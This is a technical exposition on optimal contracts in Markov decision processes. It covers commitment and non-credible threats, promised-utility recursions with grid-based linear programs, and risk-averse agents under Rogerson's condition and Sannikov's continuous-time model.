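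Wu and colleagues present their polynomial-time recursion as a way to find the best plan for a principal who announces all her contracts at the start. This seems to contradict Bollini and colleagues, who show that the same problem, finding the best Markovian commitment policy, is NP-hard.

The left-right example shows that the recursion does not solve the problem Wu and colleagues pose. The recursion gives the principal a total of 1, but their formulation also allows her to announce the threat, which raises her total to 1.056.

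Their proof uses backward induction, taking the contracts for later steps as already optimal and showing that the current contract is the best one to precede them. But those later contracts were chosen only for what they bring the principal from then on, without counting what the agent's rents would cost her earlier. Wu and colleagues also argue that announcing everything at the start loses no generality, since a principal who can predict the agent's responses can plan her later moves in advance. But the gain from commitment comes from announcing moves she will not want to make later, and by predicting the agent's responses she can only work out which moves she will want to make.

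Part of their analysis holds for a committed principal. If she has decided which action she wants in every state, working backwards finds the cheapest Markovian contracts. If the agent would have earned extra money in a later state, she can just as well pay it to him when he arrives there. Applied to the plan "left, then left after L and right after R", this method gives payments of 0.9, 1 and 0, and the correct total of 1.056. Choosing the plan is hard because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of states and steps, and she can't choose the action in each state separately.

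No correction to the paper by Wu and colleagues has appeared. Its latest listed version is dated 2 July 2024, one day after the first, and Wu's NYU Shanghai profile lists it as a working paper. Bollini and colleagues describe the paper as a study of subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is what the recursion computes.

### Promises and threats

Ivanov and colleagues know that the principal would earn more by committing, but they consider subgame-perfect equilibrium more realistic because it excludes threats that are not credible. The threat here is not credible because, after a first R, both players do better if the principal abandons it. She earns 0.156 if she carries it out and 0.5 if she offers the usual contract instead, while the agent earns nothing in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

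If the agent expects her to relent, a first payment of 0.9 is too low, and he starts by going right. Her total is then about 0.57 if she relents and 0.26 if she carries out the threat. Either way, she would have done much better without the threat.

The principal and agent can sign an enforceable long-term contract, but this works better for promises than for threats. The agent can sue if the principal breaks a promise to pay, but nobody complains if she pays more than she threatened to. To make a threat binding, the contract would have to prevent the parties from renegotiating it even when both want to.

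Some of the gains from commitment do depend on promises. When an agent in the vertex-cover problem has just moved from an edge to a generous vertex, the principal would like to switch to the frugal contract, which would raise her remaining payoff from 1/4 to 3/8. The agent would lose his rent of 1/4, so he would hold her to the original terms, and an enforceable contract is enough to prevent the switch. Such a contract also raises the joint payoff when the agent starts at an edge from 3/8 to 1/2, because without it she would offer the frugal contract and he would make only half an effort.

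Committing is not enough if the agent doesn't know the principal is bound. The principal who ends up with 0.26 kept her commitment, but she would have done better if she had been unable to commit. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which the principal is tempted to break her contract after the agent has worked hard. Only she knows how firmly she is bound, and she can neither prove it to the agent nor make the contract depend on it.

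She might instead rely on her reputation. Suppose she hires a series of agents for the two-step task. Each can see how she treated the earlier ones, and once she has relented, none will believe her threat again. Relenting gains her 0.344 now but loses her 0.056 with every later agent. She therefore does better to keep her word if she can expect at least 6.2 more agents or, with no fixed last agent, if the chance of hiring another is always at least 86%. Reputation doesn't make the threat credible if the last agent is known in advance, because she has no reason to carry it out against him, the agent before him can work that out, and the same reasoning applies back to the first agent.

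Sometimes the principal gains nothing by committing in advance. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes a multi-period model without private information. Under certain conditions, a principal in that model who can make incentives depend on history does equally well with or without commitment. The same is true in Ivanov and colleagues' model when the principal can see the agent's actions.

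### Bad luck and mistakes

Ivanov and colleagues also object that a threat can punish an agent who did nothing wrong. In the left-right example, an agent who goes left still gets R one time in ten, and both parties then miss out on a contract they would have liked. The principal's 1.056 already includes this loss, so it gives her no reason to drop the threat. The agent, whose total is halved, does have a reason to want it dropped, as does anyone who cares about the joint payoff. In the original two-routes example, the threat never punishes an agent who took the costly route, because that route always leads to the state that proves he took it.

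The figure of 1.056 holds only if the agent makes no mistakes. If he goes right at the first step by accident, or because he is still learning and experimenting, the principal's expected total falls by 0.8 with the threat and by 0.44 without it. The threat still benefits the principal if the agent does this less than about 16% of the time, so the objection is serious only for an agent who often experiments or slips.

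Smaller errors are easier to guard against. For one-shot problems, Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for the best contract when the agent may choose any action that is close enough to his best one. For longer problems, Bollini and colleagues show that a committed principal can protect herself against unfavourable tie-breaking by giving the agent a small share of her reward. She replaces each contract $p$ by

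$$(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha\,r,$$

where $r$ is her reward for the transition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this costs her at most $(H+1)\alpha$ over $H$ steps, however the agent behaves when he is indifferent. With a share of 1%, her total in the left-right example is 1.045, still more than she can earn without commitment. The agent now strictly prefers to go left at the start, and would do so even if he thought there was a 10% chance that she would relent after an R.

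## Computing the best history-dependent contract with promised utility

A committed principal can offer a different contract after every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. With 10 states, there are 10 billion possible state sequences by the tenth step, too many for her to write down a separate contract for each, let alone find the best ones.

The principal can replace the history with the current state and one number, because earlier events do not change what the agent can do from that state or what it costs him. They matter only because she wanted his later payoff to depend on them. The number is the agent's promised utility, the expected payoff, net of effort costs, that she has promised to give him from now on.

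The idea comes from *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987), which studies a principal and an agent who repeat the same task forever and discount the future. If the state variable is the agent's expected discounted utility, the best contract takes the same form in every period. In QuantEcon's *Repeated Moral Hazard*, the principal begins each period with a promised utility and uses it to determine which effort to recommend, how much to pay for each output, and what utility to promise next after each output. In an MDP she also needs to know the current state, because the task differs from state to state.

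### The recursion

Let $w$ be the current promise, and let $z(s')$ be the promise that the principal will carry into the next state $s'$. Her best value in state $s$ at step $h$ is

$$V_h(s,w)=\max_{a,\,p\ge 0,\,z}\;\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big[r_h(s,s')-p(s')+V_{h+1}(s',z(s'))\big].$$

Her choice has to satisfy two constraints. Promise keeping requires that the agent's payment minus his cost plus his next promise equal the current promise on average:

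$$\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big[p(s')+z(s')\big]-c_h(s,a)=w.$$

Incentive compatibility requires that no other action $a'$ give him more at this step:

$$\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big[p(s')+z(s')\big]-c_h(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a')\big[p(s')+z(s')\big]-c_h(s,a').$$

In the recursion for a principal who cannot commit, the agent's continuation value in each next state was a fixed number. Here the principal chooses it, within the range she can deliver. If every state has a free action, she can deliver zero by paying nothing, or more by adding a flat payment. She can't deliver less than zero, because the agent could always take the free actions.

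Nothing happens after the last step, so the principal can only promise zero utility beyond it, and $V_{H+1}(s,0)=0$. At the start she has made no promise yet, so she chooses the initial promise that gives her the highest value.

### Why one number is enough

Suppose the agent disobeys a recommendation and reaches $s'$ by luck. The principal sees only $s'$, so she carries forward the same promise as if he had obeyed. The transitions and costs from then on depend on $s'$ and his later actions, and he knows nothing about them that an obedient agent would not. The rest of the plan is therefore worth $z(s')$ to him whether or not he obeyed. This is why the incentive constraint can use the same $z(s')$ on both sides, and why the principal needs to check only one step at a time. If he can't gain by disobeying once, at any step, he can't gain by disobeying repeatedly. (If he could see part of the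 state that she could not, a past deviation might leave him with useful private knowledge, and the argument would fail.)

Bollini and colleagues prove that some plan based only on the step, the state and the agent's promised expected payoff does as well as the best history-dependent plan. Their proof starts from a best plan in which two histories reach the same state at the same step with the same promise, but are followed by different contracts. The principal can use whichever continuation earns her more after both histories. The agent's earlier choices don't change, because each history still leads to the same payoff for him.

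### Promises in the two-routes example

The table shows the best the principal can do in the shared third state of the two-routes example for several promises.

| Promise to the agent | Payment for success | Agent's effort | Principal's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/4 | half | 7/8 |
| 1/8 | 1/4 or 3/4, with equal chances | half or full | 17/16 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | full | 5/4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | full | 1 |

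A principal who couldn't commit would always choose the promise of 1/4, since it gives her the highest value. With commitment, she promises 1/4 after the costly route and 0 after the free one. The agent makes no decision at the second step, so each promise stays the same through that step. The promise of 1/4 equals the agent's cost of taking the costly route, so the opening promise is zero and the principal's total is the 9/4 found earlier.

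Without the coin toss in the second row of the table, the principal could deliver a promise of 1/8 only by overpaying for half effort, which would leave her 3/4. Randomising between the contracts for 0 and 1/4 gives her 17/16. In general, a lottery between two promises delivers their weighted average and gives the principal the same weighted average of her two values, so her value is a concave function of the promise.

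Promises also explain why the best history-dependent plan can be easier to find than the best Markovian one. In the vertex-cover problem, an agent who reaches a vertex from an edge arrives with a promise of 1/4, while one who reaches it by chance arrives with a promise of 0, so the principal can solve the two cases separately.

### What a promise costs, and when to pay

In the two-step left-right example, the principal's value at the second step is 0.156 if she promises the agent nothing and 0.5 if she promises him 0.1. Between these points, it rises at a rate of about 3.44 per unit promised. Above 0.1, it falls at a rate of 1 per unit, because she can deliver anything more only by paying him out of her own money.

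For the agent to go left at the start, his payoff after L must exceed his payoff after R by 1. If the principal raises the promise after R slightly, she must raise his payoff after L by the same amount. The first change gains her 3.44 per unit with probability 0.1, and the second costs her 1 per unit with probability 0.9, so she keeps the promise after R at zero. She would raise it only if her value after R rose by more than 9 per unit, which happens when L is worth more than 2.25 to her after R. The earlier threat stopped being profitable at this same value.

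The recursion fixes the sum of the payment and the next promise, but the division between them is often arbitrary. The principal never loses by replacing a payment before the last step with an equal increase in the promise, because at worst she can add the same amount to every payment at the next step. She can therefore leave all payments until the end. In the left-right example, she could pay nothing after the first step and 2 after two Ls in a row. After one L, the agent would then expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.8 = 1 from the second step, which is just enough to make him go left at the first. Her total is still 1.056. Delaying payments without loss relies on both parties caring only about averages and not discounting the future, and on any upper limit on payments being high enough.

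### A grid of promises

The principal can work out these functions by hand in small examples, but in larger ones the corners may multiply from step to step, so Bollini and colleagues approximate the functions with tables. They assume that no payment exceeds some bound $B$, so no promise exceeds $HB$. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Choose a grid step $\delta$ and allow only the promises $0,\delta,2\delta,\dots$ up to $HB$.
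2. Begin with a table $M_{H+1}$ that gives the value 0 to a promise of zero and $-\infty$ to every other promise.
3. Working backwards from step $H$, find the best way to deliver each promise $w$ in each state $s$, using the table for the following step. Record the principal's value in $M_h(s,w)$, or $-\infty$ if she cannot deliver the promise.
4. For each possible starting state, choose the opening promise with the highest value.

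The principal needs to remember only the current promise to follow the resulting plan. At each step she looks up the contract and recommendation for the current state and promise, sees the next state, and looks up the next promise.

The difficult part is the optimisation in step 3. For every action $a$, the principal chooses a probability $\alpha_a$ of recommending it, a contract $p^a$ to offer with the recommendation, and a promise $z(a,s')$ for each next state. She maximises

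$$\sum_a\alpha_a\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big[r_h(s,s')-p^a(s')+M_{h+1}(s',z(a,s'))\big].$$

This problem is not a linear program, because it multiplies the probabilities by the payments and restricts the next promises to the grid. Bollini and colleagues relax it by letting the next promise be a weighted average of grid promises, which they value at the same weighted average of the table entries. They also let the amount the agent receives differ from the current promise by up to $\delta$.

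A change of variables removes the remaining products. The principal chooses $\alpha_a$ and the product $\gamma^a(s')=\alpha_a p^a(s')$, rather than $\alpha_a$ and $p^a(s')$. She treats the weights on the grid promises in the same way. The objective and constraints are linear in these new variables. After solving the linear program, she recovers each payment by dividing $\gamma^a(s')$ by $\alpha_a$.

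If the solution includes a next promise between two grid points, the algorithm rounds it to the neighbour with the higher table value. This doesn't lower the principal's value. Because the table is concave in the promise, the average value that the linear program used is no higher than the value on the line between the two neighbours, which is no higher than the larger of their two values.

### Why the agent may disobey

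With a coarse grid, the small errors in promise keeping can change the agent's choice. Suppose the grid step in the two-routes example is 0.1. In the shared state, the principal can then deliver anything from 0 to 0.2 when the promise is 0.1. She delivers 0.2, because her value there rises until the agent gets 1/4. At the second step after the free route, she can carry forward a promise of 0.1 when the current promise is 0, and she does so for the same reason. An agent promised nothing for taking the free route therefore gets 0.2. The costly route still gives him 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so he takes the free route, and the principal gets 1.175 instead of the total of 2.25 in the table.

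A plan is $\epsilon$-incentive compatible if the agent can gain at most $\epsilon$ by disobeying. At each step, the tolerance in the linear program and the rounding together can make the agent's payoff differ from his promise by up to $2\delta$. These differences add up over the remaining steps, and he may be able to exploit them at every step, so the total grows with $H^2$. Bollini and colleagues bound his gain by $4H^2\delta$. To keep it below a chosen $\epsilon$, they set

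$$\delta=\frac{\epsilon}{4H^2}.$$

They prove that the resulting plan, if the agent obeys it, gives the principal at least as much as the best exactly incentive-compatible plan. This is possible because the resulting plan doesn't have to satisfy the constraints exactly.

Their proof mistakenly assumes that rounding changes the agent's payoff by the same amount whichever action he takes. In fact, rounding can raise the promise in one next state and lower it in another, and his actions lead to these states with different probabilities. This can change his gain from choosing one action over another by up to $2\delta$ at every step except the last. The original bound still holds because all the errors, including this one, add up to at most $2(H^2-1)\delta$, which is less than $4H^2\delta$. The same mistake occurs in the proof that the principal's value is high enough, where the promises of the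 best plan are rounded. That proof can be fixed by representing each promise exactly as an average of its two neighbours, which the linear program allows.

### Repairing the plan with a share of the reward

An agent will disobey for even a slight gain, and the principal may lose a lot as a result. In the left-right example, when she paid 0.99 instead of 1 for L, he gained only 0.008 by going right, but she lost most of her payoff. Unlike the agent in the one-shot problems that Bacchiocchi and colleagues study, the agent here always takes his best action, and the approximation comes entirely from the grid.

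Bollini and colleagues solve this by giving the agent a share of the reward, which also guards against unfavourable tie-breaking. With a share of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, each payment $p$ becomes

$$p'=(1-\sqrt{\epsilon})\,p+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,r,$$

where $r$ is the principal's reward for the transition. This extends a technique that Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen developed for one-shot problems in *The Complexity of Contracts* (2021).

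To see why it works, write the share as $\alpha$, so that $p'=p+\alpha(r-p)$. On top of his original payment, the agent now receives a fraction $\alpha$ of whatever the principal would have kept. If a course of action would have given him $U$ and her $V$ under the original contracts, it now gives him

$$U+\alpha V.$$

Suppose he would have received $U$ by obeying, and now prefers some other plan that would have given them $U'$ and $V'$. Then $U'+\alpha V'\ge U+\alpha V$, which rearranges to

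$$V-V'\le\frac{U'-U}{\alpha}\le\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}.$$

Any disobedience that he still finds worthwhile can therefore cost her at most $\epsilon/\alpha$. She also gives up a fraction $\alpha$ of what she keeps, which is at most $\alpha H$ if the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=\sqrt{\epsilon}$, her total loss is at most

$$\sqrt{\epsilon}+H\sqrt{\epsilon}=(H+1)\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

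The share $\alpha=\sqrt{\epsilon/H}$ gives a better guarantee because it minimizes the sum $\epsilon/\alpha+\alpha H$. The minimum is $2\sqrt{H\epsilon}$, which over 10 steps is about $6.3\sqrt{\epsilon}$, compared with $11\sqrt{\epsilon}$ at $\alpha=\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

Changing the payments may change which actions the agent takes, so the principal computes the agent's best response to the new contracts and recommends those actions instead. She then recalculates each promise as the payoff he will actually receive. If two old promises now give him the same payoff in the same state and step, she keeps the one whose continuation is better for her. The final plan is exactly incentive compatible.

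In the two-routes example with a grid step of 0.001, the agent could gain 0.002 by taking the free route. A share of $\sqrt{0.002}$, or about 4.5%, makes him prefer the costly route and leaves the principal with 2.15. If she used the general bound instead of his actual gain, she would take $\epsilon$ to be 0.036, give him 19%, and keep only 1.82, which is less than the 2 she could earn with a Markovian policy. She can find his actual gain by solving his MDP with the current promise as part of the state. A share of 0.2% would be enough here, and she would keep nearly all of the 2.25.

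### Earlier linear programs for promised utility

Phelan and Townsend had already combined promised utility with grids and linear programming in 1991, for an agent who dislikes risk. In the form that QuantEcon presents, the principal has a current promise $w$ and chooses the joint probability $\Pi(a,q,c,w')$ of an action, an output, a level of consumption for the agent and a next promise. Each of these comes from a finite list. The agent's utility need not be linear in consumption, but the problem is linear in the probabilities. If he disobeys, the same contract applies but the outputs have different probabilities, so the incentive constraint is

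$$\sum_{q,c,w'}\big[u(c,a)+\beta w'\big]\Pi(a,q,c,w')\;\ge\;\sum_{q,c,w'}\big[u(c,a')+\beta w'\big]\frac{P(q\mid a')}{P(q\mid a)}\,\Pi(a,q,c,w').$$

Here $u$ is his utility in the current period and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The fraction is a likelihood ratio, which converts the probability of each combination if he obeys into its probability if he takes $a'$ instead.

Because the horizon is infinite, the method can't work backwards from a last step. It starts from a guess at the principal's value for each promise, solves one linear program per promise to improve the guess, and repeats. The programs grow quickly. QuantEcon's one-period example has 4 effort levels, 2 outputs and 81 consumption levels, so the program for each promise has 648 probabilities to solve for. Allowing 100 possible next promises would raise this to 64,800. Bollini and colleagues assume a risk-neutral agent, so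 they need a grid only for the promises and can let payments vary continuously. They also include a state that the agent's actions change, and they bound the error from the grid.

*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) uses similar promises in a setting where a sender influences a receiver with information instead of money. At each step, the sender observes something the receiver cannot see and recommends an action. As with contracts, the best plan may depend on the history, and finding a nearly best Markovian plan is NP-hard. A plan based on promises again avoids this difficulty.

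The sender can see the receiver's actions and stops making recommendations if he disobeys. The receiver's payoff from then on no longer depends on any promise, so a promise only has to be a lower bound on what he gets by obeying. A principal with a hidden-action agent has to be more exact, because an agent who disobeyed may still reach the next state and receive the same promised payoff. If she delivers more than she promised in some state, she may tempt him to choose actions that make that state more likely.

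Bernasconi and colleagues also compute only an approximate solution, a plan under which the receiver can gain at most $\epsilon$ by disobeying. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\epsilon$. Their sender makes no payments, so it can't share the reward with the receiver, as the repair for contracts requires.

### Computing time and assumptions

Zhang and Fang describe Bollini and colleagues' algorithms as efficient methods for computing optimal policies. More precisely, the algorithms find a policy as close to the best as the principal likes, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy she wants. This is much faster than listing histories, but the guarantee still requires a very fine grid. If rewards and payments are at most 1 and she wants to be within 0.1 of the best total over 10 steps, she needs an $\epsilon$ of about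 0.00008 and a grid spacing of about 0.0000002. That makes 48 million promises for each state and step, each with its own linear program. Twenty steps would require about 29 times as many promises per state and step. A coarser grid may do well in practice, as it does in the two-routes example, but she would have to check the resulting plan herself.

The algorithm also needs finite sets of states and actions, because it fills a table for every state and considers every action in each cell. The principal must know the costs, rewards and transition probabilities. An error in any of them could make the agent disobey, although the share of the reward limits the damage if he gains little by disobeying. The bound on payments keeps the grid finite, but a bound that is too low may rule out contracts the principal would otherwise use.

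Risk neutrality lets the principal add payments and promises together as amounts of money, and it keeps the incentive constraints linear in the payments. A risk-averse agent would value an extra payment less when he was already well paid, so the size and timing of each payment would matter, and the repair would no longer give him $U+\alpha V$.

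## Agents who dislike risk

A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed wage to a gamble with the same average pay. To motivate him, the principal has to base his pay on outcomes that depend partly on luck, and he accepts that risk only if she pays him more on average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), describes the same tension in car insurance. Full cover would relieve drivers of all losses due to bad luck, but it might make them careless, so insurers leave drivers to bear part of the loss.

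### What the risk costs

Suppose the agent in the one-shot left-right example gets utility $\sqrt w$ from a payment of $w$, and going left lowers his utility by 0.8. He could earn 1 elsewhere without effort, so he accepts a contract only if it gives him a utility of at least 1.

If the principal could see his action, she would pay a flat wage of 3.24 for going left, because $\sqrt{3.24}-0.8=1$. When the action is hidden, the contract has to give him a utility of $u_L$ after L and $u_R$ after R such that

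$$u_L-u_R\ge 1,\qquad 0.9\,u_L+0.1\,u_R-0.8\ge 1.$$

The cheapest solution is $u_L=1.9$ and $u_R=0.9$, so the principal pays 3.61 for L and 0.81 for R. The average payment is 3.33, which is 0.09 more than if the principal could see the action.

With this utility function, the average payment equals the square of the average utility plus the variance of the utility. If L has probability $q$ after effort, effort raises that probability by $\Delta$, and effort costs $c$, the extra cost is therefore

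$$q(1-q)\left(\frac{c}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

as long as the payment for R does not fall below zero. If left and right gave L with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the extra cost would be 0.84 instead of 0.09.

In the risk-neutral example, the principal lost 0.1, which the agent gained as a rent. Here the principal loses 0.09, but nobody gains it, because the agent gets only what he could have got elsewhere. This loss can also prevent worthwhile effort, since the principal would pay for visible effort if L were worth more than 2.8 to her, but for hidden effort only if L were worth more than about 2.91.

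The principal can't avoid the loss by letting the agent keep the whole reward in return for a fixed fee, as she could if he were risk-neutral. With this arrangement, his income would differ between L and R by the full value of L. Under the best contract it differs by only 2.8, so the arrangement would expose him to unnecessary risk whenever L is worth more than that.

### Spreading rewards and penalties

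The agent now does the task twice. He cannot save or borrow, so he spends each payment when he receives it. If the principal offered the one-shot contract both times, she would pay 6.66 on average, compared with 6.48 if effort were visible.

She can do better by spreading the reward for a first L over both periods. The first outcome must still change his total utility by 1, but half of this change can come from his pay now and half from his pay later. The table shows the best contract.

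| | After a first L | After a first R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First payment | 3.42 | 1.82 |
| Second payment, for L | 3.80 | 2.10 |
| Second payment, for R | 0.90 | 0.20 |

This contract costs 6.615 on average. Halving the gap in utility divides the variance by four, but the agent bears this smaller variance in two periods, so the risk cost of the first task falls from 0.09 to 0.045. The risk cost of the second task stays at 0.09 because no later period remains to spread it over. Over three periods, the total risk cost would be 0.165 with spreading and 0.27 without it.

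The contract also requires the agent to stay after bad luck. After a first R, he expects a utility of only 0.55 from the second period, although he could get 1 elsewhere. If he were free to leave, the principal would have to give him at least 1, and the best contract would cost 6.656. She would save almost nothing by spreading.

### Rogerson's condition

Rogerson (1985), in *Repeated Moral Hazard*, found the general rule behind this contract. Let $w_1$ be the first payment and $w_2$ the second. After every first outcome $o_1$, the best contract satisfies

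$$\frac{1}{u'(w_1)}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{u'(w_2)}\,\middle|\,o_1\right].$$

Marginal utility $u'(w)$ is the utility the agent gets per unit of money from a little more money, so $1/u'(w)$ is what it costs the principal to give him one more unit of utility. The condition makes this cost today equal to its average tomorrow.

Georgiadis's *Module 9* gives the proof. Suppose the principal lowers the agent's utility from today's pay by a small amount $\epsilon$ and raises his utility from tomorrow's pay by $\epsilon$ whatever happens. His total utility is unchanged on every path, so he makes the same choices. She saves $\epsilon/u'(w_1)$ today and spends $\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}[1/u'(w_2)]$ more tomorrow. Unless these amounts are equal, she can gain by making this change or its reverse. The same argument works in an MDP because the change affects neither his effort nor the transitions. It assumes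 that the agent's utility from pay is separate from his cost of effort, that both parties discount the future equally, and that no limit on payments prevents the change. The lecture notes *Dynamic Moral Hazard* give a version for a risk-averse principal, in which the ratio of her marginal utility to the agent's replaces the inverse of his marginal utility.

The contract must therefore have memory. If the second payment did not depend on the first outcome, the right-hand side would be the same after L and R. The first payment would then have to be the same too, and the agent would have no reason to work in the first period.

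The agent would also like to save. The average of an inverse is at least the inverse of the average, so the condition implies

$$u'(w_1)\le\mathbb{E}[u'(w_2)\mid o_1].$$

In the example, a little extra money after a first L is worth 0.270 per unit to the agent now and 0.283 in the next period. After a first R, the figures are 0.370 and 0.421. He would therefore want to save in both cases, but the principal prevents it because a wealthier agent has less to lose from a bad result. If he secretly saved 0.1 after a first L, the gap in utility between L and R in the second period would shrink from 1 to 0.974, and he would go right. Saving and then going right would gain him 0.021 in total.

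Under this condition, how average pay changes over time depends on the agent's utility function. With square-root utility, it rises slightly, by 0.09 in the example. With logarithmic utility, it stays constant, because the inverse of marginal utility is the wage. With $u(w)=-1/w$, it falls.

### When a bank balance can replace memory

Suppose now that the agent has a bank account that the principal can see, and each contract can specify how much he saves or borrows. The account pays and charges no interest. The principal can then reproduce the two-period contract with two separate one-period contracts.

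| | After a first L | After a first R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First wage | 3.525 | 1.125 |
| Bank balance | 0.1025 | −0.6975 |
| Second wage, for L | 3.70 | 2.80 |
| Second wage, for R | 0.80 | 0.90 |

After a first R, he borrows 0.6975 and spends 1.82, as under the long-term contract. If he left for the other job, he would earn 1, repay the loan and have 0.3025 left, which would give him a utility of 0.55. The principal only has to give him that same utility to make him stay, and the cheapest contract that does this and makes him work leads to the same spending as the long-term contract. She needs to know his balance but not his earlier results.

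Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, gave general conditions under which a sequence of short-term contracts does as well as the best long-term one:

1. Contracts can use all public information.
2. The agent can save and borrow on the same terms as the principal.
3. Whenever the parties agree a new contract, both know each other's preferences and what the agent's actions can achieve from then on.
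4. Among the best incentive-compatible contracts, making the agent better off always makes the principal worse off.

The last condition ensures that the principal never needs to carry out a punishment that also hurts her. It fails in the risk-neutral left-right example with limited liability, where both parties gain if she drops her threat to pay nothing after a first R. The second condition also fails there, because an agent who can never owe money can't borrow against future pay. This is why the principal in that model gains from committing in advance.

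The third condition fails if the agent can save in secret. *Dynamic Moral Hazard* explains that an agent who plans to shirk saves more because he expects a poor result. To deter him from combining shirking with secret saving, the principal has to offer steeper incentives in the second period than an agent who has not saved secretly would need. Once the agent has spent his first payment as the principal intended, both parties would prefer a less risky contract, so the original is vulnerable to renegotiation.

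Exponential utility, $u(w)=-e^{-\rho w}$, avoids this problem when the cost of effort is also measured in money. Here $\rho$ measures the agent's dislike of risk. Extra wealth multiplies his utility by the same factor whatever he does, so it doesn't change which gambles he accepts or what incentive he needs.

Short-term contracts are common in long relationships, and the usual explanation is that a complete long-term contract is expensive to write and enforce. Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, instead study how much efficiency the parties lose when they can't sign one.

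### Plambeck and Zenios's maintenance problem

Zhang and Zenios (2004), in *A Dynamic Principal-Agent Model with Hidden Information*, trace the finite-horizon MDP model in Plambeck and Zenios's *Performance-Based Incentives in a Dynamic Principal-Agent Model* directly to Fudenberg and colleagues' work on short-term contracts. According to Tian and colleagues, the agent in this model has exponential utility that adds up over periods, and he can borrow and save at the same interest rate. Limited liability does not protect him.

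Under these assumptions, Plambeck and Zenios use dynamic programming to find the optimal payments. The payment scheme is memoryless and satisfies a generalised form of Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the system has reached.

A simple version shows how the recursion works. Let effort cost money, let the agent's outside option be worth zero in every state, and leave out interest and discounting. With $n$ periods left, he spreads any gain or loss over all of them, so he treats a gamble now as if his dislike of risk were only $\rho_h=\rho/n$. The certain sum that he values as much as the contract $p$, if he takes action $a$, is

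$$\mathrm{CE}_a(p)=-\frac{1}{\rho_h}\ln\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\rho_h p(s')}.$$

For each action, the principal finds the contract with the lowest average payment, $K_h(s,a)$, under which this sum just covers the cost of $a$ and no other action would give him more than zero. She then solves

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\left\{\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\big[r_h(s,s')+V_{h+1}(s')\big]-K_h(s,a)\right\}.$$

This is an ordinary MDP in which $K_h$ replaces the cost of the action. The agent's future contracts are worth the same to him in every state, so he has no reason to steer towards any particular state. The principal therefore does not need to track rents or promises.

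In Plambeck and Zenios's maintenance problem, the manager's effort matters only while the machine is down, when he chooses between high and low effort and so affects the chance that it is up in the next period. Take the earlier weekly repair chances of 0.5 with effort and 0.25 without, an effort cost of 1, and $\rho=0.2$. The simple version gives these payments for a week that begins with the machine down:

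| | Effort visible | Hidden, ten weeks left | Hidden, last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment if repaired | 1 | 3.06 | 3.92 |
| Payment if still down | 1 | −0.98 | −0.83 |
| Average payment | 1 | 1.04 | 1.55 |

Incentives are cheaper early on because the agent has more weeks over which to spread the resulting gain or loss. With ten weeks left, the principal should pay for effort if having the machine up next week is worth at least 4.16 more to her than having it down. In the last week, the difference must be at least 6.18.

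The agent pays a fine whenever the machine stays down. If it stayed down in each of the first five weeks despite his effort, he would have lost nearly 10. The agent in the original model can run up large debts in the same way. Tian and colleagues note that history is irrelevant in that model only because borrowing and saving carry the same interest rate and utility is exponential.

Their own maintenance contract is for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. He gains at least a fixed amount from each repair, and each breakdown reduces his promised utility. If the smallest effective reward for repair is at least as large as the smallest effective penalty for breakdown, the principal always uses these minimums. Otherwise, his promised utility may become too low to reduce by the full penalty, and she then relies on a chance of dismissal. She may also reward him by more than the minimum.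 For the weekly repair task above, a risk-neutral agent with limited liability would need a payment of 4 per repair. The average payment would be 2, which is more than the risk-averse agent costs even in the last week.

### Careers in continuous time

Without exponential utility and a bank, the principal again must track promised utility. *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2008) makes this tractable by using continuous time. Cumulative output $X$ grows at a rate equal to the agent's effort $a$, plus random noise of size $\sigma$. The principal is risk-neutral and sees only output. The agent gets utility $u(c)$ from spending at rate $c$, loses utility $h(a)$ from effort, and cannot receive negative pay. Both discount the future at rate $r$.

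The state variable is the agent's continuation value $W$, which changes according to

$$dW=r\big(W-u(c)+h(a)\big)\,dt+rY\,(dX-a\,dt).$$

The first part is predictable. The principal's debt to the agent grows with interest and falls as she gives him utility now. The second part depends on whether output is above or below what the intended effort would produce on average. The larger $Y$ is, the more the agent gains from extra output and the harder he works. When effort costs are smooth and effort is positive, the principal sets $Y=h'(a)$, the lowest value that motivates effort $a$, because a higher value would only add risk.

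Her best profit $F(W)$ solves the differential equation

$$F(W)=\max_{a,c}\left\{a-c+F'(W)\big(W-u(c)+h(a)\big)+\frac r2\,F''(W)\,h'(a)^2\sigma^2\right\}.$$

The last term is the cost of risk. It is negative because $F$ curves downwards, and its size grows with noise and with stronger incentives. As the parties become more patient, $r$ approaches zero and so does this cost, which is why a very patient agent can be motivated at almost no cost. The optimal pay satisfies $1/u'(c)=-F'(W)$ whenever pay is positive, so one more unit of utility costs the principal the same whether she provides it now or promises it for later. Sannikov notes that very different wage paths satisfy Rogerson's condition, so little can be inferred about the path from that condition alone.

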